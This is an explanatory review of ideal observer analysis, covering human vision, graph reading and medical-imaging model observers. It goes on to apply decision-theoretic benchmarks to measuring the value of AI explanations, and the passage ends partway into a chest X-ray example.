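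A wrong limitation can close the gap too. Someone who mistakenly thought that the forgetful technician skipped readings would also get 100%. So a limitation that fits well is only a candidate explanation. For example, the simulation that identified faces from 2% of the pixels looked promising until the researchers checked its overall efficiency.

Geisler reduces the guesswork by using only limits that scientists have measured separately. In his sequential ideal observer analysis, the researcher first describes everything the display might send to the eye, including random variation in photons. The researcher then models the stages of the eye in order, such as the blur of the lens and the size and spacing of the light-sensitive cells, and works out the best possible decision from each stage's output. This usually requires a different ideal observer for each stage.

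Processing cannot add information, so the ideal observer's performance can only stay the same or fall from one stage to the next. Each fall measures the information lost at that stage, and any gap between the ideal observer at the last stage analyzed and the person must come from later stages.

Colour vision is an extreme case. The eye has three types of colour-sensitive cell, and each responds in the same way to every photon it absorbs, whatever the wavelength. Two different lights can therefore produce the same response in all three types. An ideal observer given the light itself could tell them apart, but one given only the cells' responses would have to guess, so no amount of training could teach a person to see the difference.

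*Preneural limitations on letter identification in central and peripheral vision* applies this analysis to letters. Its ideal observer was limited by the computer screen, the eye's optics and the cones, the light-sensitive cells used in daylight. When each letter consisted of many pixels, changing the pixels' width hardly affected how well this observer identified it. If people did worse after such a change, the cause would have to lie beyond the cones. The width did affect the ideal observer when letters had few pixels, so some of the loss in that case would occur at or before the cones.

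Pelli and Farell discuss a study in which Banks, Geisler and Bennett compared how well people and an ideal observer limited by photon noise could see fine stripes. People needed about 500 times as much energy as the ideal observer, an efficiency of 0.2%, and this efficiency stayed constant as the stripes got finer. Photon noise could therefore explain how the threshold changed with stripe width, but not why people needed so much more energy. Pelli and Farell attribute most of that loss to equivalent noise, which the earlier study could not measure separately because it added no noise to the display. They also report that equivalent noise rises away from the centre of gaze in step with the fall in density of ganglion cells, the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain. This suggests modelling the ganglion cells next.

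Sequential analysis is limited by its need for an accurate numerical model of every stage. Geisler stopped his analysis at the light-sensitive cells because the stages up to that point were the best understood.

### Letting a computer do one of the steps

Many vision scientists think that people recognise an object by first detecting its features, such as short lines, and then combining them. In *Learning to detect and combine the features of an object*, Suchow and Pelli (2013) found a way to test these two steps without a model of the nerve cells involved. Because people cannot switch off either step at will, Suchow and Pelli wrote a program for each step that performs it as well as possible, and called these programs "bionic crutches".

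They also invented an alphabet in which they knew every feature. As Dambrot (2013), in *Step by step*, describes it, each letter consists of small striped patches on a three-by-three grid. A patch can tilt left or right in any of the nine positions, which gives 18 possible features. The researchers then tested four arrangements:

| Who detects the features | Who combines them | What the result measures |
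|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | The person's overall efficiency |
| Person | Computer | The person's efficiency at detecting |
| Computer | Person | The person's efficiency at combining |
| Computer | Computer | The best possible score with two steps |

When the person did the detecting, they saw a single faint feature in noise. When they did the combining, they saw the computer's list of detected features in high contrast, so the features were easy to see. But the list contained mistakes, and the person still had to work out which letter had most likely produced it. Because the computer did its step as well as possible, any shortfall from the best two-step score came from the person.

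The person's overall efficiency equalled the product of the two step efficiencies. For example, someone who is 10% efficient at detecting and 70% efficient at combining would be 7% efficient overall. We would expect this if the steps lose information independently. If poor detecting means that a person needs ten times as much energy, and poor combining multiplies that by 1.4, the person needs 14 times as much in total. The result is good evidence that the two tests captured the whole process, because a large loss anywhere else would have made overall efficiency lower than the product.

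These efficiencies compare the person with an ideal observer that also has to work in two steps. This requirement roughly halved the ideal observer's own efficiency, because a detector that reports only whether each feature is present discards how strong the evidence was. A feature that was almost detected then counts the same in the combining step as one that was clearly absent. People did just as well when forced to work in two steps as when they were free to use any method. If they normally judged the whole letter at once, the restriction should have made them worse too, so the result suggests that they normally work in two steps.

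With practice, people learned to combine features four times as fast as they learned to detect them, and after 1,000 trials they were seven times as efficient at combining as at detecting. Suchow and Pelli think this explains why some visual skills are much easier to learn than others. Suchow told Dambrot that people improve little at detecting a faint flicker even after weeks of practice, but quickly learn to identify foreign letters. Training is therefore promising when people have trouble combining features, but a clearer display may help more when they have trouble detecting them.

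The method only works if the researcher can divide the task into steps, knows what one step passes to the next, and can program the best way to do each. The artificial alphabet met these conditions by design. Suchow said he would like to extend the method to faces, but nobody has a comparable list of the features in a face.

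## Has the method worked on images and graphs made to inform people?

People make graphs and medical scans to inform someone, so these are more like AI explanations than the alphabet Suchow and Pelli invented for an experiment. Researchers have compared people with ideal observers on both graphs and scans. The comparisons helped explain why people get more from a graph than from a table at a glance. They also showed that some software makes scans look clearer but leaves less information in them for detecting disease.

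### The same numbers in three formats

In *Efficiency of graphical perception*, Legge, Gu and Luebker (1989) measured how well people extract an average from a graph or a table. On each trial, a computer drew one set of random numbers from each of two bell curves with the same spread and centres one standard deviation apart. It displayed the sets side by side for 0.3 or 1 second, then covered them with a pattern of Xs so that no afterimage could help. The observer had to choose the set from the curve with the higher centre.

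The numbers appeared in one of three formats. The table had two columns of whole numbers. The scatterplot had a mark for each number, placed higher for larger numbers. The luminance display had a bar for each number, brighter for larger numbers. The ideal observer averages each set and picks the higher average. Apart from a little rounding, every format contained the same information, so the ideal observer would do equally well with all three. Any difference in efficiency between formats therefore comes from how well people used the information.

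The ideal observer has a d′ of 1 when it sees one number from each set, and √10, or about 3.16, when it sees ten from each. In a choice between two sets, the share of correct answers is Φ(d′ ÷ √2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. With ten numbers per set, the ideal observer is therefore right 98.7% of the time. The table below gives the average efficiencies of one observer, T.T., with ten numbers per set and 0.3 seconds to look, and what they imply.

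| Format | Efficiency | d′ | Correct answers | Numbers per set an ideal observer would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatterplot | 60% | 2.45 | 96% | 6 |
| Luminance bars | 19% | 1.38 | 84% | 1.9 |
| Table | 16% | 1.26 | 81% | 1.6 |

T.T. did no better with a table than an ideal observer would with fewer than two of the ten numbers in each column, even though the percentages correct make tables seem tolerable. Poor eyesight was not the cause. With only one number in each set, the other observer, Y.G., was close to 100% efficient, and two people with severely impaired vision used the scatterplots about as efficiently as the main observers did.

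### Why the tables and bars did worse

If someone can read only a fixed number of entries in 0.3 seconds, doubling the table's length will halve their efficiency, whereas someone who takes in the whole display at once will stay equally efficient. Lines that Legge and colleagues fitted to the two observers' results show that doubling the amount of data cut efficiency by 42% and 46% with tables, but by only 15% and 22% with scatterplots. When T.T. had a full second, her efficiency rose from 16% to 34% with tables but hardly changed with scatterplots. Given several minutes, a person could work out both averages by hand, so the case against tables applies only to quick reading.

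The researchers then used the equivalent-noise method, with five numbers per set. The ideal observer's line had a slope of 0.18. With tables, the observers' lines had slopes of 0.98 and 1.13. Dividing 0.18 by each slope gives sampling efficiencies of 18% and 16%, which means the observers used a little less than one number in five. Their lines started near zero, which means they handled the numbers they did use well.

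With luminance bars, both lines started well above zero, which points to internal noise, or random errors inside the observer. T.T.'s slope of 0.33 gives a sampling efficiency of 55%, so she also lost some information through incomplete sampling. Another test supports the noise explanation. T.T.'s efficiency was 41% when the two sets had average brightnesses of 90 and 135 units, but only 13% when the averages were 90 and 105. Internal noise of a fixed size would have this effect, because it matters more when the differences on the screen are small. The eye also compresses differences between bright lights, but a simulated observer with only that flaw was still at least 98% efficient.

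A designer could therefore help people read tables quickly by showing fewer entries, and help them read the bars by using a wider range of brightness. Legge and colleagues also tried sorting each set by size. Sorting makes no difference to the ideal observer, but it shows a hurried reader where to find the middle and extreme values. When T.T. had to pick the more widely spread set, sorting raised her efficiency with tables shown for one second from 21% to 40%. It did not significantly help her compare averages, and it made the spread of the luminance bars harder to judge.

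An observer can be highly efficient without using every number. Both human observers judged spread in scatterplots best with about ten numbers per set. A simulated observer that used only the gap between the highest and lowest marks showed the same pattern, with efficiency peaking at 85%. People may have been using a similar shortcut.

The study tested only two observers, both highly practised, so the exact percentages may not hold for ordinary readers. The gap between scatterplots and tables is more trustworthy because it was large and both observers showed it.

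### Judging the data and judging the picture

A CT scanner records X-ray shadows of the body from many angles, and software computes an image from them, a step called reconstruction. More software may then remove noise or adjust the contrast before a radiologist sees the image. Any of these steps can lose information.

Medical imaging researchers therefore assess the scanner's data and the displayed image separately. They use an ideal observer for the data, because its score limits how well anyone can do with the resulting image, and people or models of people for the displayed image, because people will read it. The ICRU, an international commission on radiation measurement, set out a framework of this kind in its Report 54, *Medical Imaging – The Assessment of Image Quality* (1996). Since tests with human readers take a lot of time and money, it proposed analysing the scanner's data first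 to find the conditions most worth testing on people.

Researchers in this field usually report performance as AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the probability that an observer gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with a lesion than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In a two-choice task like the one with the scatterplots, AUC is the proportion of correct answers.

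### The Hotelling observer and its human-like version

To calculate a true ideal observer, a researcher needs the probability of every possible image with and without a lesion. The Hotelling observer is a simpler substitute. It multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and reports a lesion if the total is high enough. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*, give its weights as

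w = K⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the average difference between images with and without the lesion. K, the covariance matrix, records how much each pixel varies and how closely pixels vary together. No other weights put the average totals for the two kinds of image further apart relative to their spread.

K matters because neighbouring pixels often share noise. Suppose the technician has one thermometer on the machine and another on the wall, and their readings vary equally. A fault raises the machine's reading by one standard deviation and leaves the wall's unchanged, so the machine's reading alone gives a d′ of 1. Both readings rise and fall with room temperature, and their correlation is 0.8. The Hotelling observer subtracts 0.8 times the wall reading from the machine reading, which removes much of the shared variation and raises d′ to 1.67. The non-prewhitening matched filter, a cruder model, uses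 Δ alone as its weights, so it would ignore the wall thermometer.

The Hotelling observer is the ideal observer if the pixel values are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix K whether or not there is a lesion. Otherwise, it misses any information that a weighted sum of the pixel values cannot capture.

K is also huge. A 64-by-64 picture has 4,096 pixels, so K has almost 17 million entries, and Li and colleagues used 200,000 simulated images to estimate it. The channelized Hotelling observer first reduces the picture to a few numbers, or channels, each measuring how strongly a particular pattern is present, and then applies the Hotelling weights to those numbers. With ten channels, Li and colleagues used only 4,000 images.

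The choice of channels determines which observer the model represents. *Human observer performance on in-plane digital breast tomosynthesis images* used one set of 20 channels to approximate the full Hotelling observer as closely as possible, and another set to mimic human vision. Human-like channels usually respond to separate bands of coarse or fine detail, and researchers often add internal noise to lower the model's score to a human level.

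These models have had mixed success in predicting human performance. Yao and Barrett (1992), in *Predicting human performance by a channelized Hotelling observer model*, found that the channelized model agreed well with people on processed images with uneven backgrounds, where both the plain Hotelling observer and the non-prewhitening filter failed. Burgess (1995), in *Comparison of non-prewhitening and Hotelling observer models*, found that simple channels could account for human performance on various backgrounds, but not for the effect of changing the viewing distance.

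Avanaki, Espig and colleagues (2015), in *On anthropomorphic decision making in a model observer*, describe a much larger failure. Two people looked for a small round lesion at a known position in simulated breast scans, each a stack of 32 slices. As the background became more cluttered, one reader's AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.675 and the other's from 0.926 to 0.606. The AUC of a channelized Hotelling observer, which already included several features of human vision, fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. The readers' errors in clutter were mostly missed lesions. They seemed to need several signs at once, such as a spot brighter than both its surroundings and the same place in the slices before and after. Avanaki and colleagues, most of whom worked for a display manufacturer, built a new model that requires all these signs and becomes noisier as clutter increases. It predicted the steep human decline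 better, but they had designed it after studying these same readers' mistakes, so it still needs to be tested on new readers.

The channelized model also performs poorly when the lesion could be anywhere. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* (2026) addresses this by applying an ideal observer to thresholded images and comparing it with people.

### How efficient people are at finding a faint spot

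Abbey and Eckstein (2014), in *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, measured human efficiency directly. Five people looked for a faint, blurred spot in four textures of noise, from fine static to cloudy patterns like those in breast X-rays. In one task, cross-hairs marked the only place the spot could be, and people said whether it was there. Their average efficiency was between 35% and 59%, depending on the texture. In the other task, the spot was always somewhere in a square search area, and people clicked on where they thought it was. Efficiency was higher in this task, between 63% and 82%.

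When people had to search, they needed about twice as much contrast as they did at the marked place. Their efficiency still rose, as in Tjan and colleagues' test with silhouettes in unknown positions, because the ideal observer's threshold went up by an even larger factor. Abbey and Eckstein suggest that people never make full use of the cross-hairs and remain slightly unsure where to look.

People might also have had trouble keeping a steady standard for saying "yes", which the clicking task did not require. To check, Abbey and Eckstein had three of the five people search for a spot that was present only half the time. This task required them to keep a standard as well as search, yet their efficiency was even higher, at 78% to 92%. At that level, training or a better display could improve performance only slightly.

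### Processing that helps people, and processing that loses lesions

Efficiency was lowest in the fine static, so Abbey and Eckstein passed those images through a filter that strengthened coarse detail relative to fine detail. A computer could reverse the filter, so it does not affect the ideal observer's score. But the three people who tried the filtered images reached an efficiency of 66% at the marked place and 80% when searching, compared with averages of about 35% and 63% in the main experiment. Classification images suggested that efficiency rose because people had given too little weight to coarse detail in the original static, and the filter brought their weighting closer to the ideal.

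*Quantitative study of deconvolution and display mappings for long-tailed point-spread functions* (Rolland, Barrett and Seeley, 1989) found that reversing some of the blur from scattered radiation improved human detection, and that adjusting the range of greys improved it further. This kind of processing makes existing information easier to use.

Noise removal is riskier, as Yu and colleagues found with heart scans. Li and colleagues trained neural networks to remove noise from simulated nuclear-medicine images, some of which contained a small lesion. All the main model observers detected the lesion less well in the denoised images, even though those images scored much better on the usual measures. The typical pixel error fell from 75 to about 11.5, and similarity to the noise-free image rose from 0.37 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For the approximate ideal observer and the Hotelling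 observer, deeper networks caused larger losses in detection, even as they brought the images closer to the noise-free originals.

The researchers also looked for the step that lost the information, much as Geisler did with the stages of the eye. They applied a version of the Hotelling observer to the output of successive layers in a simplified network. In a network with 15 layers, AUC was 0.638 at every layer they checked up to the 13th, then 0.616 in the finished picture. The last layer merges 32 intermediate versions of the picture into one, which removed some of what distinguished the lesion. This small drop in AUC amounts to a loss of about 30% of the information this observer had been using, if we convert both values to d′ and compare their squares.

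In a related test, the networks degraded small lesions the most. They had been trained to minimize the average error over all pixels, and a small lesion covers so few pixels that erasing it barely increases that average.

A weak observer can still benefit from such processing. In the same study, a shallow neural network detected lesions better after light noise removal. Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*. They restored simulated brain scans from a weak MRI machine to resemble scans from a stronger one. In one setting, networks with fewer than four processing modules did better on the restored scans, while larger networks did better on the originals. In a harder task with three possible answers, restoration helped networks of every size, though the largest gained little.

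Lu and colleagues describe these results in terms of usable information, the information about a target that a specified class of predictors can extract. Processing can increase the usable information, though not the total, by doing work that those predictors cannot do themselves. Whether restoration would help radiologists depends on whether they resemble the small networks or the large ones, which can only be learned by testing radiologists.

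### Neural networks as ideal observers

Until recently, researchers could calculate ideal observers only for fairly simple images. Now they can approximate an ideal observer by training a neural network on many images labeled "lesion" or "no lesion" to estimate the probability of a lesion. This probability always rises with the likelihood ratio, so a network that estimated it perfectly would be an ideal observer. Researchers typically start with a small network and add layers until doing so stops helping.

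Li, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Application of learned ideal observers for estimating task-based performance bounds*, first checked this approach on two tasks simple enough to solve exactly, and the network's AUC was statistically indistinguishable from the correct value. They then simulated a breast CT scanner and trained separate networks on its raw data and on images reconstructed from it. They used two reconstruction methods, a standard formula and the same formula followed by a U-Net, a type of neural network, to clean up the images.

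When the scanner took X-rays from only 32 angles, the U-Net raised the pictures' similarity to the true anatomy from 0.69 to 0.999. But the AUC fell from 0.870 to 0.845 for detecting a lesion of known shape and position, and from 0.849 to 0.792 for telling a spiky lesion from a smooth one. The U-Net lowered AUC in 27 of the 28 comparisons. In the other, AUC rose from 0.6925 to 0.6950. The U-Net's only input was the formula's pictures, so a true ideal observer's AUC could not have risen. The rise must come from chance or imperfect training.

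The networks that read raw data can show that information is missing. If doctors need an AUC of 0.9 and even a near-ideal observer gets only 0.8 from the raw data, no reconstruction software can make up the difference, and the scanner has to collect more data. *Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods* (Li, Kc and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning to MRI scans that save time by taking fewer measurements. In its preliminary simulation, the limit on detection performance fell as the scans got faster. A U-Net again made the pictures look much better without improving detection, and in scans at least four times faster than normal, the small lesion vanished from its pictures.

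Other researchers are looking for better approximations. *Score-Based Ideal Observer Approximation via Denoising Score Matching for Signal-Known-Exactly Detection Tasks* (2026) trains a network to learn how an image's probability changes as its pixels change. *Constructing efficient channels for ideal observers using the conjugate gradient method* (2026) returns to channels, aiming to reduce an image to a few numbers that keep the information an ideal observer needs.

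### Known signals, known noise and an agreed task

The researchers could make these comparisons because they usually knew the right answer. Legge and colleagues generated the numbers themselves, and the imaging researchers inserted lesions into simulated bodies. They could therefore score every response and make as many examples as they needed. For the breast scans, Li and colleagues created 114,400 backgrounds to train their networks, and they acknowledge that the method needs a lot of data.

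They also knew how chance entered the data. A model observer can give misleading results when that knowledge is incomplete. *Nonprewhitening model observers in the Fourier and spatial domain* warns that modern CT reconstruction, including deep learning, can invalidate the usual way of calculating the non-prewhitening filter. Variation between patients also matters. Li and colleagues compared two simulated scanners that used the same total dose of radiation, one spreading it over 256 angles and the other over 32. The scanners performed equally well when every image showed the same breast, but the 256-angle scanner performed better when the breasts differed.

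Finally, the researchers had an agreed task. *Task-based measures of image quality and their relation to radiation dose* (Barrett, Myers and colleagues, 2015) reviews how measures of image quality vary with the task and the observer. Imaging researchers can accept this dependence because doctors use many scans to answer the same question, whether there is a lesion. But small changes to that question matter. A scanner that seems adequate for checking a known spot may be nearly useless for finding a new one. With 32 angles and the standard formula, AUC fell from 0.870 for a lesion of known shape and position to 0.600 when both could vary.

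## What would an ideal reader of an AI explanation be?

People use explanations of AI systems for many different tasks, not one agreed task like finding a lesion, so researchers need a way to define an ideal reader for any of them. They take it from decision theory, which breaks a task into five parts:

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The fact that matters, which the reader does not know | Whether it will freeze tonight |
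| Action | What the reader can choose | Salt the car park or not |
| Utility | The score for each action in each state | Minus 100 for ice on an unsalted car park, minus 10 for wasted salt, otherwise 0 |
| Signal | What the reader sees | A chart of the forecast |
| Joint distribution | How often each signal occurs together with each state | How often it freezes after each kind of forecast |

The ideal reader knows the joint distribution of signals and states. It uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each state given the signal, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) adds that researchers must be able to identify the true state to score anyone's decisions. A question such as "How satisfying did you find this explanation?" therefore has no ideal reader, because it has no true state to score answers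 against.

### Whether to salt the car park

The salting example comes from Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, who developed this approach for experiments on charts. The forecast low is always 5°C, but the standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, each equally often, which makes the chance of freezing 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, respectively.

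Someone who never looks at the chart knows only that the average chance of freezing is 7.96%. Salting improves the expected score only when the chance is above about 9%, so their best policy is never to salt, which loses 7.96 points a night on average. This average score is the prior-only baseline, the best expected score of a decision-maker who knows the base rates and ignores the individual case.

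An ideal reader knows how the signals relate to the truth. Given a chart of the uncertainty, this reader salts when the standard deviation is 4 or 5 and loses only 5.69 points a night. That expected score is the rational benchmark. It is 2.27 points better than the baseline, and this difference is the value of the information in the chart. A chart that shows only the expected low looks the same every night, so its benchmark is no better than the baseline. Anyone who did badly with that chart would have lacked the information to do better.

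Researchers can do this calculation before they recruit anyone, and it may expose a flaw in the design. Suppose they pay participants a dollar per decision, minus a cent for each point lost. An ideal participant would earn 92 cents without the chart and 94.3 cents with it. Real participants who ignored the chart might have decided that an extra 2.3 cents per decision was not worth the effort.

Wu and colleagues see the baseline as their main addition to ideal observer analysis because it shows what a person could score without the information being tested. They reanalysed an experiment in which people used charts of predicted bus arrivals to decide when to leave for the stop. The original study reported that with one of the best charts, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the optimal payoff. But a person who picked one good departure time and never looked at a chart would have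 earned 92.1%, 90.1% or 96.4% of the optimum, depending on the scenario.

### Seeing the difference and acting on it

People may score below the benchmark because they did not notice what the chart showed, or because they noticed and chose badly. To separate these causes, Wu and colleagues give the ideal reader the person's own choices instead of the chart. The best score the ideal reader can reach from those choices is the calibrated score. The gap between the benchmark and the calibrated score is the belief loss, and the gap between the calibrated score and the person's actual score is the optimization loss.

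Suppose someone misunderstands the task and salts on exactly the wrong nights. They lose about 11.5 points a night, but their choices still contain all the useful information in the chart, because anyone who did the opposite would match the benchmark. Someone who ignores the chart and never salts loses only 7.96 points a night, but their choices contain no information. The first person needs clearer instructions, and the second needs a reason to look at the chart or a chart they can read.

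Yes-or-no choices can hide the difference. A third person salts only when the standard deviation is 5 and loses 6.09 points a night. The ideal reader can't improve on these choices, so the whole shortfall counts as belief loss. But this person may have correctly recognized a standard deviation of 4 and thought the 10.6% risk too small to justify salting. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest offering finer choices or asking people directly how probable they think each state is.

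The method was used on an experiment in which people saw charts of a fantasy sports team's predicted scores and decided whether to hire a new player. Participants also estimated how likely the team was to score higher with the player than without. Their hiring decisions scored well above the baseline, while their probability estimates did much worse. But the calibrated scores for the estimates were considerably higher, which suggests that people had extracted much of the information and had trouble turning it into a probability.

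### When one signal is better for every task

As with the clerk's "mostly red" card, a signal can lose nothing for one task and a lot for another. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives a set of numbers that we can read as results of a medical test:

| Result | Patient is ill | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 60% | 10% |
| Unclear | 30% | 30% |
| Negative | 10% | 60% |

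Suppose the laboratory replaces every unclear result with "positive" or "negative" by tossing a coin. The test is then positive for 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones. Suppose also that half the patients are ill. If the doctor only has to say whether each patient is ill, the doctor is right 75% of the time with either version of the test. But now suppose a correct diagnosis earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and referring the patient to a specialist scores 0. With the original test, the doctor refers the unclear cases and earns 0.2 points per patient on average. With the coin-toss version, any diagnosis would lose points on average, so the doctor refers everyone and scores 0.

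The coin-toss version is a garbling of the original, meaning someone could produce it from the original without knowing who is ill. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved that a garbling is no better than the original for any task, just as no card can beat the clerk's list. He also proved the converse for problems with two states: if one signal is at least as good as another for every task, the second must be a garbling of the first. Other mathematicians extended the converse to more states for signals with a limited number of possible values, and in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) removed that limit.

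Most pairs of signals cannot be ranked this way. A heatmap may be better for finding which part of an image a model uses, and a set of similar cases may be better for judging whether its prediction is right. If neither is a garbling of the other, which one is more informative depends on the task.

### The benchmarks for an explanation

Guo and colleagues, whose *Explanations are a Means to an End* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, apply the same ideas to AI explanations. They write X for the features of a case, such as an X-ray image, Ŷ for the model's prediction and Z for the explanation. For any signal V, the ideal reader's expected score is

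R(V) = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

where a is the action, s the state and u the utility. The inner expectation is the average score of an action given the signal. The ideal reader picks the action for which it is highest, and the outer expectation averages the result over all the signals that might occur.

R(∅) is the prior-only baseline, R(X) the benchmark with all the features and R(Z) the benchmark with the explanation alone. R(A) is the best score the ideal reader can reach from the decisions people made without the explanation, much like the calibrated score for charts. People's own average score is B with the explanation and B₀ without it. The differences between these scores answer different questions:

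| Difference | Name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| R(X) − R(∅) | Theoretic value | The most anyone could gain by using the features instead of the base rates alone |
| R(Z) − R(∅) | Independent part of the theoretic value | What the explanation reveals by itself |
| R(X) − R(Z) | Contextual part | What a reader must still get from the features |
| R(X) − R(A) | Human-complementary value | Information in the features that people's unaided decisions did not contain |
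| B − B₀ | Behavioural value | How much the explanation changed people's scores |

The gap between a perfect score and R(X) measures missing information, and closing it requires collecting more data. When people have seen the features, the gap between R(X) and B measures failed extraction, including any failure to act sensibly on what they extracted.

The name "theoretic value of an explanation" is misleading, because the value does not depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the first thing to check is whether any explanation could help with the task. If an ideal reader gains little from looking at individual cases, people can gain little from an explanation of them.

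The behavioural value can also exceed the theoretic value. People may start below the baseline, for instance because they don't know the disease they are looking for is rare. An explanation could then raise their scores by more than R(X) − R(∅). Guo and colleagues treat this as a sign of a badly designed task, since the researchers could have improved performance just by telling people the base rate.

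### A worthless explanation that helps

Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 is the result that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has the input and the prediction:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The argument assumes that the explanation is a fixed function of the model's input and prediction, that the reader has both, and that the reader knows how the input and prediction relate to the state and can do any calculation, however long.

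The proof uses Blackwell's theorem in both directions. A reader with the input and prediction could compute the explanation, so adding it yields only a garbling of what the reader already had. A reader with all three could ignore the explanation, so the input and prediction are also a garbling of all three. The best score must therefore be the same with or without the explanation, whatever the task. The proof also works if the explanation is partly random. Some methods, such as LIME, try out random variations of the input, but this randomness is unrelated to the state, so the reader could simulate it.

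By the same argument, the prediction also adds nothing if the reader has everything the model received, so no reader can do better than R(X).

An explanation may be worthless to the ideal reader but decisive for a person. Suppose a model receives 100 random digits and predicts whether their sum is odd or even. It adds the digits correctly but always skips one, chosen by a complicated but fixed rule, and the position of the skipped digit gives no clue to the answer. The prediction is right only when the skipped digit is even, which happens half the time. The explanation highlights the skipped digit, so a person can tell whether the prediction is right by checking whether that digit is even.

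A person has five seconds to say whether the sum is odd or even. Without the highlight, they can only guess or copy the model, and they are right 50% of the time. With the highlight, they look at one digit, keep the model's answer if that digit is even, and reverse it if odd. They are then always right, so the behavioural value is 50 percentage points. The ideal reader adds up all 100 digits and is always right with or without the highlight.

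The highlight also has no independent value. Someone who learned only that the model had skipped digit 23, without seeing the digits, would still have to guess. An explanation that gave the number of odd digits would provide the answer by itself, because the sum is odd whenever that number is odd. R(Z) is 50% for the highlight and 100% for the count, yet both raise the hurried person's score to 100%. Guo and colleagues warn that ranking explanations by their independent value may not show which ones help people most.

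They describe two kinds of imperfect reader whom an explanation could help. One works from a degraded version of the features, like the hurried person who cannot take in 100 digits. The other has the right information but chooses erratically, and can use the explanation to judge when to trust the prediction. Both readers must know something about how the explanation relates to the truth, since someone who did not know what the highlighted digit meant would keep guessing.

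### When the question is about the model

Proposition 1 applies to a doctor who wants to know about a patient, but may not apply to someone who wants to know about the model, because the explanation may then depend on the fact they want to learn.

Guo and colleagues' own auditing example has this problem. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test comment, they chose one model at random, and the reader had to say which one it was. The reader saw the comment, the text the model generated from it, and descriptions of the features most active inside the model. The researchers found these features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns.

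For a single fixed model, the input determines the internal activity, so the explanation is a function of the input. Here, however, the unknown state is which of two models produced the explanation. Suppose both models continue a comment with the same harmless words, but a feature for insults is active only in the model trained on toxic comments. From the comment and the generated text alone, even an ideal reader would give each model a 50% probability, while the feature description identifies the model. The reader could not have computed that description without already knowing which model produced it, so the example does not meet the proposition's first premise.

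The explanation would still be redundant if the generated text always revealed which model wrote it. Two separately trained models will rarely write exactly the same long text, so an ideal reader who could predict every word of both could usually tell them apart without the explanation. But a reader who knew only how such models tend to behave could learn a lot from the features.

The failure also affects the ceiling. Because the researchers picked the model at random, the comment alone gives no information about which one it was, so R(X) equals R(∅). Taken literally, the definition gives the task a theoretic value of zero, although the explanation may be enough to solve it. The correct ceiling is R(X, Ŷ, Z), the ideal reader's score with everything on the screen. In practice, Guo and colleagues estimate benchmarks by grouping inputs that share a prediction and a similar explanation, so the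 number they call R(X) in effect includes X, Ŷ and Z.

In forward simulation, an ideal reader that knows how inputs relate to outputs can predict every output without an explanation, so it cannot show whether the explanation carried useful information. A more useful ideal reader would not know which model it faced. It might know what kinds of model were possible and see the same practice examples as the participants. An explanation could then add information by ruling out some of the possible models.

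### What the reader sees and knows

The same human score can therefore result from missing information or failed extraction, depending on what people saw. If people who received only the position of the skipped digit scored 50%, the information was missing, because R(Z) is also 50%. If people who also saw the digits and the prediction scored 50%, the information was available and they failed to extract it. R(X) − R(Z) measures what the first group lacked and the second group still had to find in the digits.

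What the ideal reader knows matters just as much. In the bus experiment, one group saw only the average predicted arrival time, without its uncertainty. Every forecast in the experiment happened to have a different average, so an ideal reader who knew the full set of forecasts could work out the uncertainty from the average alone. By this standard, the display was missing no information. But in one scenario, people's choices with it contained only 47% of the value of the available information, the lowest share for any display. These people had no list of forecasts in which to look up the average, so the low share doesn't show that they read the display carelessly.

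In *A rational agent framework for improving visualization experiments*, a blog post about the benchmark, Jessica Hullman acknowledges that many experiments never tell participants the base rates, which the ideal reader needs to know. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from this difference in knowledge. Researchers can reduce this difference by telling participants the base rates and letting them practise with feedback, or by limiting the ideal reader to what participants could have learned.

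To allow for people's private information, *Explanations are a Means to an End* raises the ceiling if seeing their unaided decisions improves the ideal reader's score. The reason is that any information people use should eventually affect their decisions, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*.

Information that people have but do not use does not show up in their decisions. Suppose a doctor notices that a patient is short of breath but does not use this observation until an explanation draws attention to the heart. The doctor's earlier decisions would not reflect the observation, so with the explanation the doctor could exceed even the raised ceiling.

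An explanation can therefore be valuable because of how it leads people to use their own knowledge. Guo and colleagues mention a simple statement of a model's overall accuracy. This statement is the same for every case, so it cannot help distinguish between cases, but a warning that the model is unreliable may lead a doctor to rely more on examining the patient. For predictions, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that when an AI assists a person, what matters is usually the joint value of the AI's signal and the person's own, not the value of the AI's signal alone.

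### The chest X-ray example

Guo and colleagues illustrate their benchmarks with chest X-rays from a hospital database. The state is whether the patient has a heart problem, which they determined from blood tests. The action is whether to order a biopsy. Ordering a biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. Not ordering one scores 0.5 either way, so the ideal reader orders a biopsy when the chance of illness is above 50%.

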